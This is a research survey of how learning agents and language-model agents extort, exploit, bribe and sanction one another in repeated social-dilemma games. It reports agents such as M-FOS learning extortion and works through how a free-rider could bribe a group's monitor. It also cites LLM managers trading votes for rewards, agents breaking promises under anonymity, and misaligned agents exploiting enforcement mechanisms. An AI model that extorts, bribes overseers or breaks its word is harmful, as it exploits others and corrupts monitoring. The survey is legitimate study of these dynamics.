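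A reward of 1.5 for cooperating is an offer because refusing it leaves the recipient no worse off than before, whereas a demand for 2 with a fine of 3 for refusing is a threat.

It is hard to choose the baseline for telling threats from offers. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick proposes using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer.

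Learning agents raise the same problem. Suppose an agent fines its co-player in every round for thousands of episodes, then suspends the fine whenever the co-player gives it some reward. Suspending the fine looks like a gift if the baseline is the co-player's recent rewards. A safer baseline is what the agents would earn in the same game without incentives, because an agent cannot shift it by penalizing others.

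A *bribe* pays an agent to act against a third party or a duty. Because a bribe is an offer to the agent that receives it, the test detects harm only if it includes the third party. *Extortion*, in the game-theoretic sense, means acting so that a co-player's best response gives the extorter a disproportionate share of the gains, with or without a threat.

Nozick also required the coercer to communicate a claim that the victim finds credible and acts on. A naive learner does not consider claims. It shifts towards whatever has earned it more reward, so incentives can still steer it into the choices a coerced victim would make.

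### Exploitation through rewards

Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent, which learns what rewards to give, with a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The naive learner ended up cooperating while the LIO agent defected, and their joint environment reward was near −3, compared with about −2 for two LIO agents. The naive learner could not give rewards, so the LIO agent received no incentive to cooperate.

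In this experiment, the rewards that the LIO agent gave were not deducted from its own reward. The table shows what would happen if they were deducted and the agent gave the naive learner just over 1, the smallest amount that makes cooperating worthwhile.

| | LIO agent | Naive learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Only the naive learner cooperates, before payment | 0 | −3 | −3 |
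| The same, after payment | About −1 | About −2 | −3 |

Compared with mutual defection, the pair gains 1 in total, and the LIO agent keeps nearly all of it. The naive learner is no worse off, so the payment is an offer by this baseline. It still fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of exploitation, in which a stronger party keeps most or all of the gains from cooperation. Compared with mutual cooperation, the naive learner loses 1, and the pair's total also falls by 1.

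The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the party making it prevents the recipient from reaching something better. In his example, an employer offers tiny wages to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building boats to leave. The LIO agent's defection likewise keeps the naive learner from earning −1, but the naive learner would also defect without the payment, which weakens the comparison.

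The outcome also depends on whether the incentive is deducted from the giver's own reward. If all of it is deducted, the giver ends up with about −1, no better than under mutual cooperation. If none of it is, the giver gets 0 and so has a reason to prefer exploitation.

Such rewards may also be worthless to whoever deployed the recipient. If they exist only as numbers in a training signal, the naive learner has learned to accept −3 from the game itself, worse than the −2 it would get from mutual defection. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others, but suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, which studies interference with the process that determines an agent's reward.

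### A demand with a fine behind it

Suppose an agent demands 2 units of reward from its co-player in every round. If the co-player refuses, the agent, with probability p, gives up 1 unit of its own reward to take away 3 of the co-player's. The co-player loses 2 units by yielding and an average of 3p by refusing, so a naive learner learns to yield when p exceeds two thirds.

If they played only one round, a co-player that reasoned about the threatener's interests would ignore the demand, because the threatener would lose 1 in reward by punishing a refusal and gain nothing. A naive learner responds only to how often it has lost reward after refusing, so the threat works on it whether or not punishing is rational for the threatener.

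For example, a naive learner might start by yielding 10% of the time and adjust that probability directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the threatener punishes every refusal, the probability of yielding rises by 0.1 per update. With one round per update, the threatener loses reward on average in each of the first three rounds, is ahead overall after six, and eventually collects 2 in every round.

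A naive threatener would find it hard to keep punishing for long enough. In the earlier race between punishment and cooperation, a punisher facing a co-player that cooperated half the time had to start by punishing about 62% of defections. Under the same assumptions, a threatener enforcing this demand on a co-player that yields half the time would have to start by punishing about 96% of refusals, because yielding lowers the co-player's payoff by 2, while cooperating lowered it by only 1.

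Opponent shaping removes much of this obstacle. In the earlier example, a LIO-style agent that could impose penalties gained from punishing defection after a single update if its co-player already cooperated more than 40% of the time. The threshold is the same here, because the co-player's compliance is again worth 2 to the agent. The agent therefore has as much selfish reason to enforce tribute as to enforce cooperation.

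Once the co-player always yields, the threatener gains 2 per round and the co-player loses 2. The group's total does not change, so a researcher who measured only social welfare would miss both this extortion and the fines on cooperators in Schmid and colleagues' experiments.

### Extortion through ordinary actions

An agent can extort without any way to give or take reward. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a fixed relation between both players' scores, whatever the other does. With the usual payoffs, an extortion strategy enforces:

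extorter's average + 2 = χ × (co-player's average + 2)

Mutual defection gives each player −2, so each side of the equation measures one player's gain over that payoff. The *extortion factor*, χ, is how much the extorter gains for every unit the co-player gains. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy can be viewed as tit-for-tat when χ is 1.

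The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. The table gives one strategy that enforces a factor of 3. The last column is the extorter's gain over mutual defection in that round, minus three times the co-player's gain.

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extorter's gain − 3 × co-player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% | −0.2 | −2 |
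| Only the extorter cooperated | 30% | −0.7 | −7 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 50% | +0.5 | +5 |
| Both defected | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extorter goes from 1 to an average of 0.8. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Every entry in the last column is ten times the one beside it, so that column must average zero too. The extorter's average gain is therefore exactly three times the co-player's.

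The co-player can increase its own score only by increasing the extorter's three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives it −1.57 and the extorter −0.71. If it always defects, both get −2. The extorter therefore leaves its co-player no worse off than mutual defection would, and compared with that baseline it is making a very unequal offer.

Press and Dyson conclude that a player that only adapts to improve its own score does best by giving in to extortion. Only a player with a theory of mind, which models how its opponent thinks, can do better. For such players the game becomes an Ultimatum Game, in which one side proposes how to divide a gain and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing if it refuses.

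People sometimes give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that paired people with computer players. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy of the same type when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged a higher score than they would have from mutual cooperation.

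### Agents that learn to extort

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that agents can discover extortion on their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their method, M-FOS, observes both players' current policies and chooses its own next policy, while the co-player updates as usual. M-FOS learns from its total reward over 100 such rounds of updating.

M-FOS earned −0.51 on average against a naive learner, which earned −2.14. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was fairly cooperative, then repeatedly switched between an extortion-like policy and defection. Always defecting guarantees at least −2, so a fixed extortion strategy could not have pushed the naive learner below that. M-FOS could because the naive learner never found its best response in a single update.

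To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a co-player that saw its next policy and played an almost exact best response. M-FOS still earned −0.71, and the two scores had a nearly linear relation that favoured M-FOS. They believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to find Press and Dyson's type of extortion.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, which anticipates a co-player's next update, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. This result depended on the training method. The researchers trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and PPO and reported the better result for each matchup. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA earned almost the same, about −1 each.

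In the Coin game, M-FOS had no access to its co-player's policy and had to learn from past play. It scored 44.26 while its co-player, an ordinary PPO learner, scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. At least in this small game, then, an agent can exploit a co-player without access to its parameters.

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents learned to extort them even from a starting policy of always defecting. In the simplified Cleanup, their agents got naive learners to do much more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by earlier methods, because the river was cleaner and both sides fired fewer beams. As in the payment example, an agent can take an unfair share and still leave its co-player better off than it would probably have been otherwise.

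### When two extorters meet

If two agents both played the fixed strategy in the table above, each one's gain would have to be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both would earn −2. But if they keep learning, each can improve its score by cooperating more, because that is the best response to an extorter.

Meulemans and colleagues saw this happen. They first trained agents to extort naive learners, then let two of these agents play each other, and both became cooperative. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues reported a similar result for their sequence models. They separated the process into three steps:

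1. They trained an agent against many randomly generated players with fixed rules. It learned to work out which player it faced and adapt to it within the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They let two agents with these extortion policies play each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within episodes, and further training strengthened the effect.

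The researchers then combined the steps in a single training process, and the agents again learned to cooperate. All of these experiments used a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents played half of their episodes against random fixed players and received no labels identifying their co-players. When the researchers removed the fixed players or added labels, the agents ended in mutual defection. They no longer needed to identify a co-player from its behaviour, so they had no reason to learn to adapt within an episode and could not shape each other.

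The result does not extend to every game. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in a version of Chicken where both players lose 100 if neither swerves. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. After a single update, LOLA tended to drive straight, which usually made other learners swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96, equivalent to crashing in about 86% of rounds.

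These experiments also provide no evidence about reward channels, because the agents in all of them extorted each other through ordinary actions. Letting agents fine each other could make mutual extortion more destructive, since two agents that both refused a demand for 2 and punished each other would each lose 4 per round.

### Bribery and collusion

The LIO experiments did not test bribery, but the method has no safeguard against it, because a LIO agent's objective does not include harm to a third party unless that harm eventually affects the agent itself.

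Suppose again that four players are in the public goods game, but one has the job of fining anyone who gives nothing, and the fine is large enough to make everyone contribute. Compared with everyone contributing, a player that keeps its 20 tokens gains 12 before any fine, and each of the others loses 8. That player could pay the monitor 10 to overlook this, which would leave each of them 2 better off and each of the other two players 8 worse off.

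Either of those two players could profitably outbid the free-rider. The free-rider would pay at most 12, and the monitor loses 8 by letting it keep its tokens, so the monitor gains at most 4 from the bribe. A counter-offer of just over 4 would be enough, and would save the player who made it 8, though each would rather let the other pay. With 16 players and the same multiplier, the free-rider would gain 18 and each of the others would lose only 2. The monitor could then gain up to 16 from a bribe, and at least nine players would have to share the cost of outbidding the free-rider. Bribery is therefore most feasible when a few agents benefit and the losses are spread across many.

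The closest evidence on bribery concerns collusion. In Hughes and colleagues' game, a chip exchange between two players left the third with nothing, and Kolumbus predicts that bidders in an auction will pay each other to collude. Neither study gave an agent a duty to someone else and tested whether a co-player would learn to pay the agent to neglect it.

### What would the defences stop?

One defence is to refuse some incentives. In the payment example, the naive learner gets about −2 whether it accepts or refuses, but the LIO agent loses about 1 if the naive learner refuses. A recipient that held out for a payment of 1.5 could therefore get −1.5, the same as the giver. To do this, it would have to turn down payments that raise its reward slightly, which a naive learner does not do.

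An agent cannot avoid a fine by refusing it, because the fine takes reward without the agent's consent. The option to refuse does not prevent bribery either, because the agent offered the bribe profits from accepting it. Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts let every affected agent veto a deal. Such a veto would protect a third party harmed by a bribe, but only if agents could not pay each other outside the contract.

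*Banning penalties* would block the demand for 2 in the form described above. It would not have stopped the LIO agent, which could give only positive rewards, or M-FOS, which had no incentive channel in these games. An agent could reward its co-player regularly and then threaten to stop. Whether this counts as a threat depends on whether the co-player was entitled to the rewards, but a naive learner would respond to losing them either way. The ban would also remove a way to deter defection while giving up little reward.

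A *cap on transfers* limits how much an agent can extract. If fines cannot exceed 3, a co-player will not learn to hand over more than 3 to avoid being fined. A fine of just over 1 is enough to deter defection in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, so a cap slightly above that would keep the deterrent and prevent the demand for 2. However, the designer would need to know the scale of the rewards. A cap also cannot prevent exploitation through payments in this game, because one-sided exploitation and mutual promises to cooperate both require payments of just over 1.

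A cap can be more selective in larger groups. In the public goods example, the monitor would need more than 8 tokens to accept the bribe. A player would need just over 12 to contribute, which the other three could provide by giving slightly more than 4 each. A limit of 5 tokens between any two players would therefore block the bribe but still let the group reward contributors.

The remaining option is to commit to not yielding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coercion becomes less productive if the coercer knows its victim will not give in. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

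How well extortion works depends on what the extorter has to lose. With an extortion factor of 3, an extorter earns −0.71 from a co-player that yields and −2 from one that always defects in response. It could earn −1 from either by playing tit-for-tat instead. If it can't tell them apart, extortion is worthwhile only when more than about 78% of co-players yield. The agent that demands 2 and loses 1 punishing each refusal has no payoff from cooperation to give up, so it profits when more than a third yield.

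Holding out also lowers the co-player's own payoff. Against the extorter, it gives up about 0.43 per round by defecting instead of cooperating. Against a threatener that always punishes, it loses 3 instead of 2. Holding out partly benefits other agents that the extorter might otherwise have targeted, so each agent has an incentive to leave resistance to others, much as it does with punishment.

A commitment also works only if it comes before the other side's. When M-FOS started from a random policy in Chicken, LOLA drove straight and earned 0.87, while M-FOS earned −0.94. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, M-FOS earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. If both sides commit, as the two LOLA agents effectively did, they crash.

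## Do language-model agents sustain cooperation with rewards and sanctions?

A language-model agent reads the rules of a game and a record of earlier rounds as text, then replies with its choice. Researchers usually keep the model's weights fixed throughout, so losing reward to a fine doesn't update its policy as it would a naive learner's. The fine appears as a number in the agent's next prompt, and whether it deters free-riding depends on how the model responds.

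These agents can also sanction from the first round, without first learning by trial and error what a sanction does. The drawback for researchers is that the models' training text probably includes descriptions of the human experiments.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people gradually moved to a group that allowed sanctions. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds, each with three steps:

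1. Each agent joins either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The contributions within an institution grow by a factor of 1.6, and its members share the result equally.
3. Every agent gets another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning institution see what the others gave and can spend these tokens on them. A reward costs 1 and gives 1, while a punishment costs 1 and removes 3.

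Agents keep whatever they don't spend. Each earns 52 per round if all contribute everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. In a full group of seven, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so an agent earns about 15.4 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them. The other six could cancel this gain by spending one punishment token each.

The agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous data about everyone. Their labels changed every round, so no agent could repay another for an earlier reward. The prompt did not suggest a goal, and the agents were asked to give a reason for every choice.

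The researchers tested four conventional models and five versions of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran each five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting, which they ran once because of the cost.

| Model | Contribution (out of 20) | Earnings per round | Time in sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
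| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43.7 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

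The conventional models, listed first, built up cooperation and sustained it. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gradually left the sanctioning institution and eventually contributed nothing. o3-mini, on its low and medium settings, kept contributing around 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini (high) switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

Only some of the reasoning models became free-riders, although the paper's subtitle applies the term to reasoning models in general. The paper defines free-riding as giving 5 tokens or fewer, which o1-mini did 69% of the time and o3-mini (medium) never did. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the gap between them and the other models could reflect something else about how OpenAI trained them.

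Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave. When deciding what to contribute, the conventional models mentioned encouraging cooperation 92% of the time, compared with 28% for o1-mini. But when choosing an institution, both mentioned maximizing their payoff about 94% of the time. The conventional models therefore cooperated while claiming to pursue their own earnings. (A stated reason is only more text from the model, and may not be what produced the choice.)

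### Rewards, punishments and lost earnings

Every model in the table rewarded more than it punished, whereas the people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Rewards in this game are zero-sum transfers, so they don't change the group's total, but each token spent on punishment destroys 4.

This makes it possible to estimate how much each group lost to punishment. Before sanctions, an agent earns on average 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For GPT-4o this comes to 48.2, almost exactly what it earned. GPT-4o-mini contributed more and would have earned 48.9 without sanctions, but it earned 41.4. The 7.5 difference corresponds to nearly two punishment tokens per agent per round. On its high setting, o3-mini lost more than 10, which left it with less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

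It is less clear that the sanctions produced the cooperation, because the researchers never ran the game without a sanctioning institution. Llama contributed 94% of its tokens when a punishment removed 1 instead of 3, and 92% when punishing cost 3 instead of 1. It also contributed about 94% whether the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5. Llama may cooperate by default, with little influence from the sanctions.

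Under the same changes, o1-mini's contributions ranged from 7% to 31% of its tokens. It contributed least when the multiplier was 2.5, although a higher multiplier returns more of each contributed token to the contributor. Each variation was a single run, so the differences may be noise.

### Adding punishment to the same game

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play the standard four-player game for ten rounds, with and without punishment. To remove 3 tokens from another player, a model spent 1 of its own.

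In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. With the language models, contributions fell slightly at every size:

| Parameters (billions) | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
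| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that agents who contributed more also received more punishment. This tendency was strong at three of the six model sizes and close to zero at two, and only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. Revenge does not explain the punishment of high contributors, since the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next.

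The prompt might partly explain this result. As printed in the paper, the punishment prompt lists what each member put in the pot and the price of a point, but doesn't repeat that everyone shares the pot. An agent that relied on this text alone could not tell that a large contribution had helped it.

Teo cautions that the pattern of who got punished changed with model size and wording, so it needs replication. Teo also notes that the agents may have punished more than the data show, because the software recorded zero punishment when it could not read an agent's reply.

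In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a larger test of the same game with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and found a similar but less uniform effect. Punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment.

Contributions fell most in the models that bought the most punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84) and did not change in the two models that never bought any. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The causation could also run the other way, because agents have more to punish when contributions fall.

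Most of these models also had little room to improve. Without punishment, eight of eleven ended the game giving at least 78% of their tokens, compared with about 15% for people. Alsobay and colleagues' online groups also cooperated well without punishment and gained little from it. Limited room to improve explains the results less well for Teo's models, which ended the game giving between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens.

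*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model trained with reinforcement learning on collective rewards. The researchers tested a small version at several points in its training, using a public goods game it had not trained on. Without punishment, it contributed 81% of its tokens at step 100, 31% at step 150, and 50% to 53% near the end of training. With punishment, it contributed 94% to 97% throughout.

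As contributions fell, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often in their written reasoning, but did not use openly self-interested language more often. They may have been trying to avoid being exploited, a risk that the threat of punishment could reduce by making others' contributions more certain.

### Labels and instructions

To find out whether the word "punishment" was putting agents off, Teo gave the same sanction four different names. The table shows final-round contributions:

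| Parameters (billions) | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, and the word "punishment" produced the highest contributions at three of the four sizes. Teo therefore attributes the fall in cooperation to the sanction's economic cost.

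The table does not really support that conclusion. The 14-billion-parameter model gave 4.8 tokens more when sanctions were labeled "punishment" than when they were labeled "points". That difference is about twice the largest effect of punishment in the main comparison, which used the label "deduction". With the label "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model gave slightly more than it did without sanctions. This suggests that either the label matters or the results vary a lot between runs, and both would make an average effect of −2 hard to interpret.

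Other changes in wording can have much larger effects. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking another model to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. Although the game is different, the second result shows that a single instruction can create a gap as large as the one between conventional and reasoning models.

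Advice in the prompt also affects how much agents earn. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play several short games, most of which rewarded defection, before a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons for the next prompt. These agents averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for agents that skipped the short games. Earnings rose to 251.1 when the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider options carefully, so it was the lessons that lowered earnings, not the short games themselves.

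### Managers, messages and elections

A group can give one agent the job of punishing instead of letting every agent do it. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, with five agents playing a 20-round public goods game. One agent, the manager, could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token came out of the manager's own earnings and lowered or raised another agent's earnings by 3. An agent gained 13.6 by keeping all its tokens, so the manager's punishment budget could deter two complete free-riders at a time.

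The prompt told agents to maximize their own total earnings. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so their headline rates overstate how well agents cooperated. Without a manager or messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 100% of the time but gave only half of its tokens. GPT-4o did almost the same. Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time, and Qwen Plus never did.

Exchanging messages may account for most of the improvement in cooperation that Seyedin and colleagues report for Grok and Qwen when a manager could punish them. Grok's cooperation rose from 16% with neither messages nor a manager to 100% with both. In a separate experiment with messages but no manager, it reached 95%. Qwen's cooperation reached 62% with messages alone, and between 56% and 76% with messages and a manager.

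Comparing mixed groups gives better evidence for sanctions because they all could send messages. With an elected manager, every mix of five different models cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without a manager, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the mixes that included Qwen and barely changed in the one that did not.

These results come from at most five runs per setting, and the paper gives no estimates of variation. The variation may be large, since Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although both used groups of the same model with no manager and no messages.

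Groups rarely replaced their managers. Single-model groups never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. When managers received a salary of 5 tokens per round, offers to trade votes for rewards became more common. Three models that had made no such offers began to make them, and only GPT-4o still made none. This is close to the bribery described earlier, since the manager uses a power it holds on behalf of the group to buy votes. But the two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from the vote to the reward. The researchers also admit that it's hard to tell corruption from ordinary leadership in these messages.

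They also varied who could see the punishments. When everyone could see who had punished whom and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a public promise about their contributions. When punishments were anonymous, they broke promises in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of messages, respectively. These changes are in the expected direction but small. DeepSeek never broke a promise in either condition, and Qwen broke its promises about 21% of the time in both.

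In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184 to 128. Larger contributions can only raise the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishment. In contrast, Alsobay and colleagues found that communication did more than anything else to make punishment work among people.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so.

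### Where the results conflict

The price of sanctions can't explain why the studies disagree, because a punishment removed 3 tokens for each one spent in all four of the main experiments. They differ more in other respects:

| Study | Models | What the prompt asks for | Rounds | Effect of punishment on contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Conventional and reasoning models | A choice with reasons, no set goal | 15 | No comparison |
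| Teo | Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters | A number only | 10 | Slightly lower |
| Bin Tareaf | Small open-weight models | A choice, with optional reasons | 10 | Lower in four of nine models |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Six commercial model families | Maximum earnings for oneself | 20 | Probably higher in mixed groups |

The high contributions in the first study can be consistent with the falls in the next two, because the first measures how much agents give when sanctions are available, while the others measure how much sanctions change what they give. A model like Llama could give a lot when sanctions are available even if the sanctions have no effect on how much it gives.

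The prompt's importance is clearest where two studies used the same models. Teo and Bin Tareaf both tested Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters in the four-player game. Without punishment, the smaller model ended at 15.6 tokens in Teo's version and 9.6 in Bin Tareaf's, while the larger one ended at 12.5 and 15.8. The ranking of the two models reversed, although the payoffs and number of rounds were the same. Differences in settings such as sampling temperature may have contributed.

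Whether the game has a known end has a smaller effect. Teo's largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had a known length of ten rounds. The smaller models gave about the same either way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts included the current round number but apparently not the total, which might have helped cooperation.

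Cooperation also varies by developer. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of Anthropic's models fell within 2.5 percentage points of each other, while OpenAI's two newest small models stayed below 7%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in comparable one-shot games. These newer models differ so widely, on both sides of the human average, that results from one are a poor guide to another. Developers have also replaced many of the models used in the sanctioning experiments, such as GPT-4o, from 2024.

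### Strategy or recall?

A language model that has read about public goods experiments might repeat what people did in them instead of working out what to do. If it copied people throughout, it would start by contributing about half its endowment, give less as the rounds went on, and give more once punishment became available. If it calculated its best reply, it would contribute nothing in a ten-round game without sanctions. Most of the models tested did neither. In Bin Tareaf's test, eight of eleven began close to the human average, but none was near it by the last round.

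Changing a game's payoffs so that copying published behaviour earns fewer points would help show whether a model is calculating or recalling. Bin Tareaf did this with an Ultimatum Game over 100 points. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, although rejecting normally earns nothing. In the altered version, rejecting earned 40 points, so a player should refuse any lower offer. A model that calculates would therefore refuse an offer of 33 or 37, while one that recalls the usual human behaviour would probably accept it.

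Only one of twelve models, a small reasoning model, used the right threshold for rejecting offers. It rejected over 95% of offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were applying the human threshold. It also defected in 32% of final rounds in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating was always better. Whether models said they recognized a game did not predict how they played it.

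Madmoun and Lahlou in effect ran a similar test in the public goods game, although they present it as a case of higher stakes. They raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4. With four players, someone who contributes a token then loses nothing, and each of the others gains a token. Agents without messages still gave only 55%, hardly more than the 48% they gave at the lower multiplier, but they gave everything when they could send messages.

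Teo found some sign of calculation in the largest Qwen model. When the prompt stated what the others would give, the model gave about half a token more for each extra token the others would give, much as people do. But telling it that the current round was the last made almost no difference. Teo attributes this to the model retrieving a fixed level of cooperation for a type of game and not updating it during play. More capable models may behave differently, since Teo notes that those in Affonso's test did defect in the last round.

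A similar test for sanctions would give an agent a made-up history of fines and vary their size. In the four-player game, an agent gains 3 tokens by withholding 5, so a fine of 2 should not deter it and a fine of 4 should. If its contributions changed between those two values, even under an unfamiliar label and a different cover story, recall would be an unlikely explanation.

Reasoning models would be the most interesting subjects for further tests of sanctions. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o1-mini spent 72% of its time in the institution without sanctions, where free-riding was the profitable choice, which is consistent with careful attention to incentives. To test whether sanctions can make such a model cooperate, researchers would have to place it in the sanctioning institution and fine it more than the 15.4 tokens it gains by free-riding.
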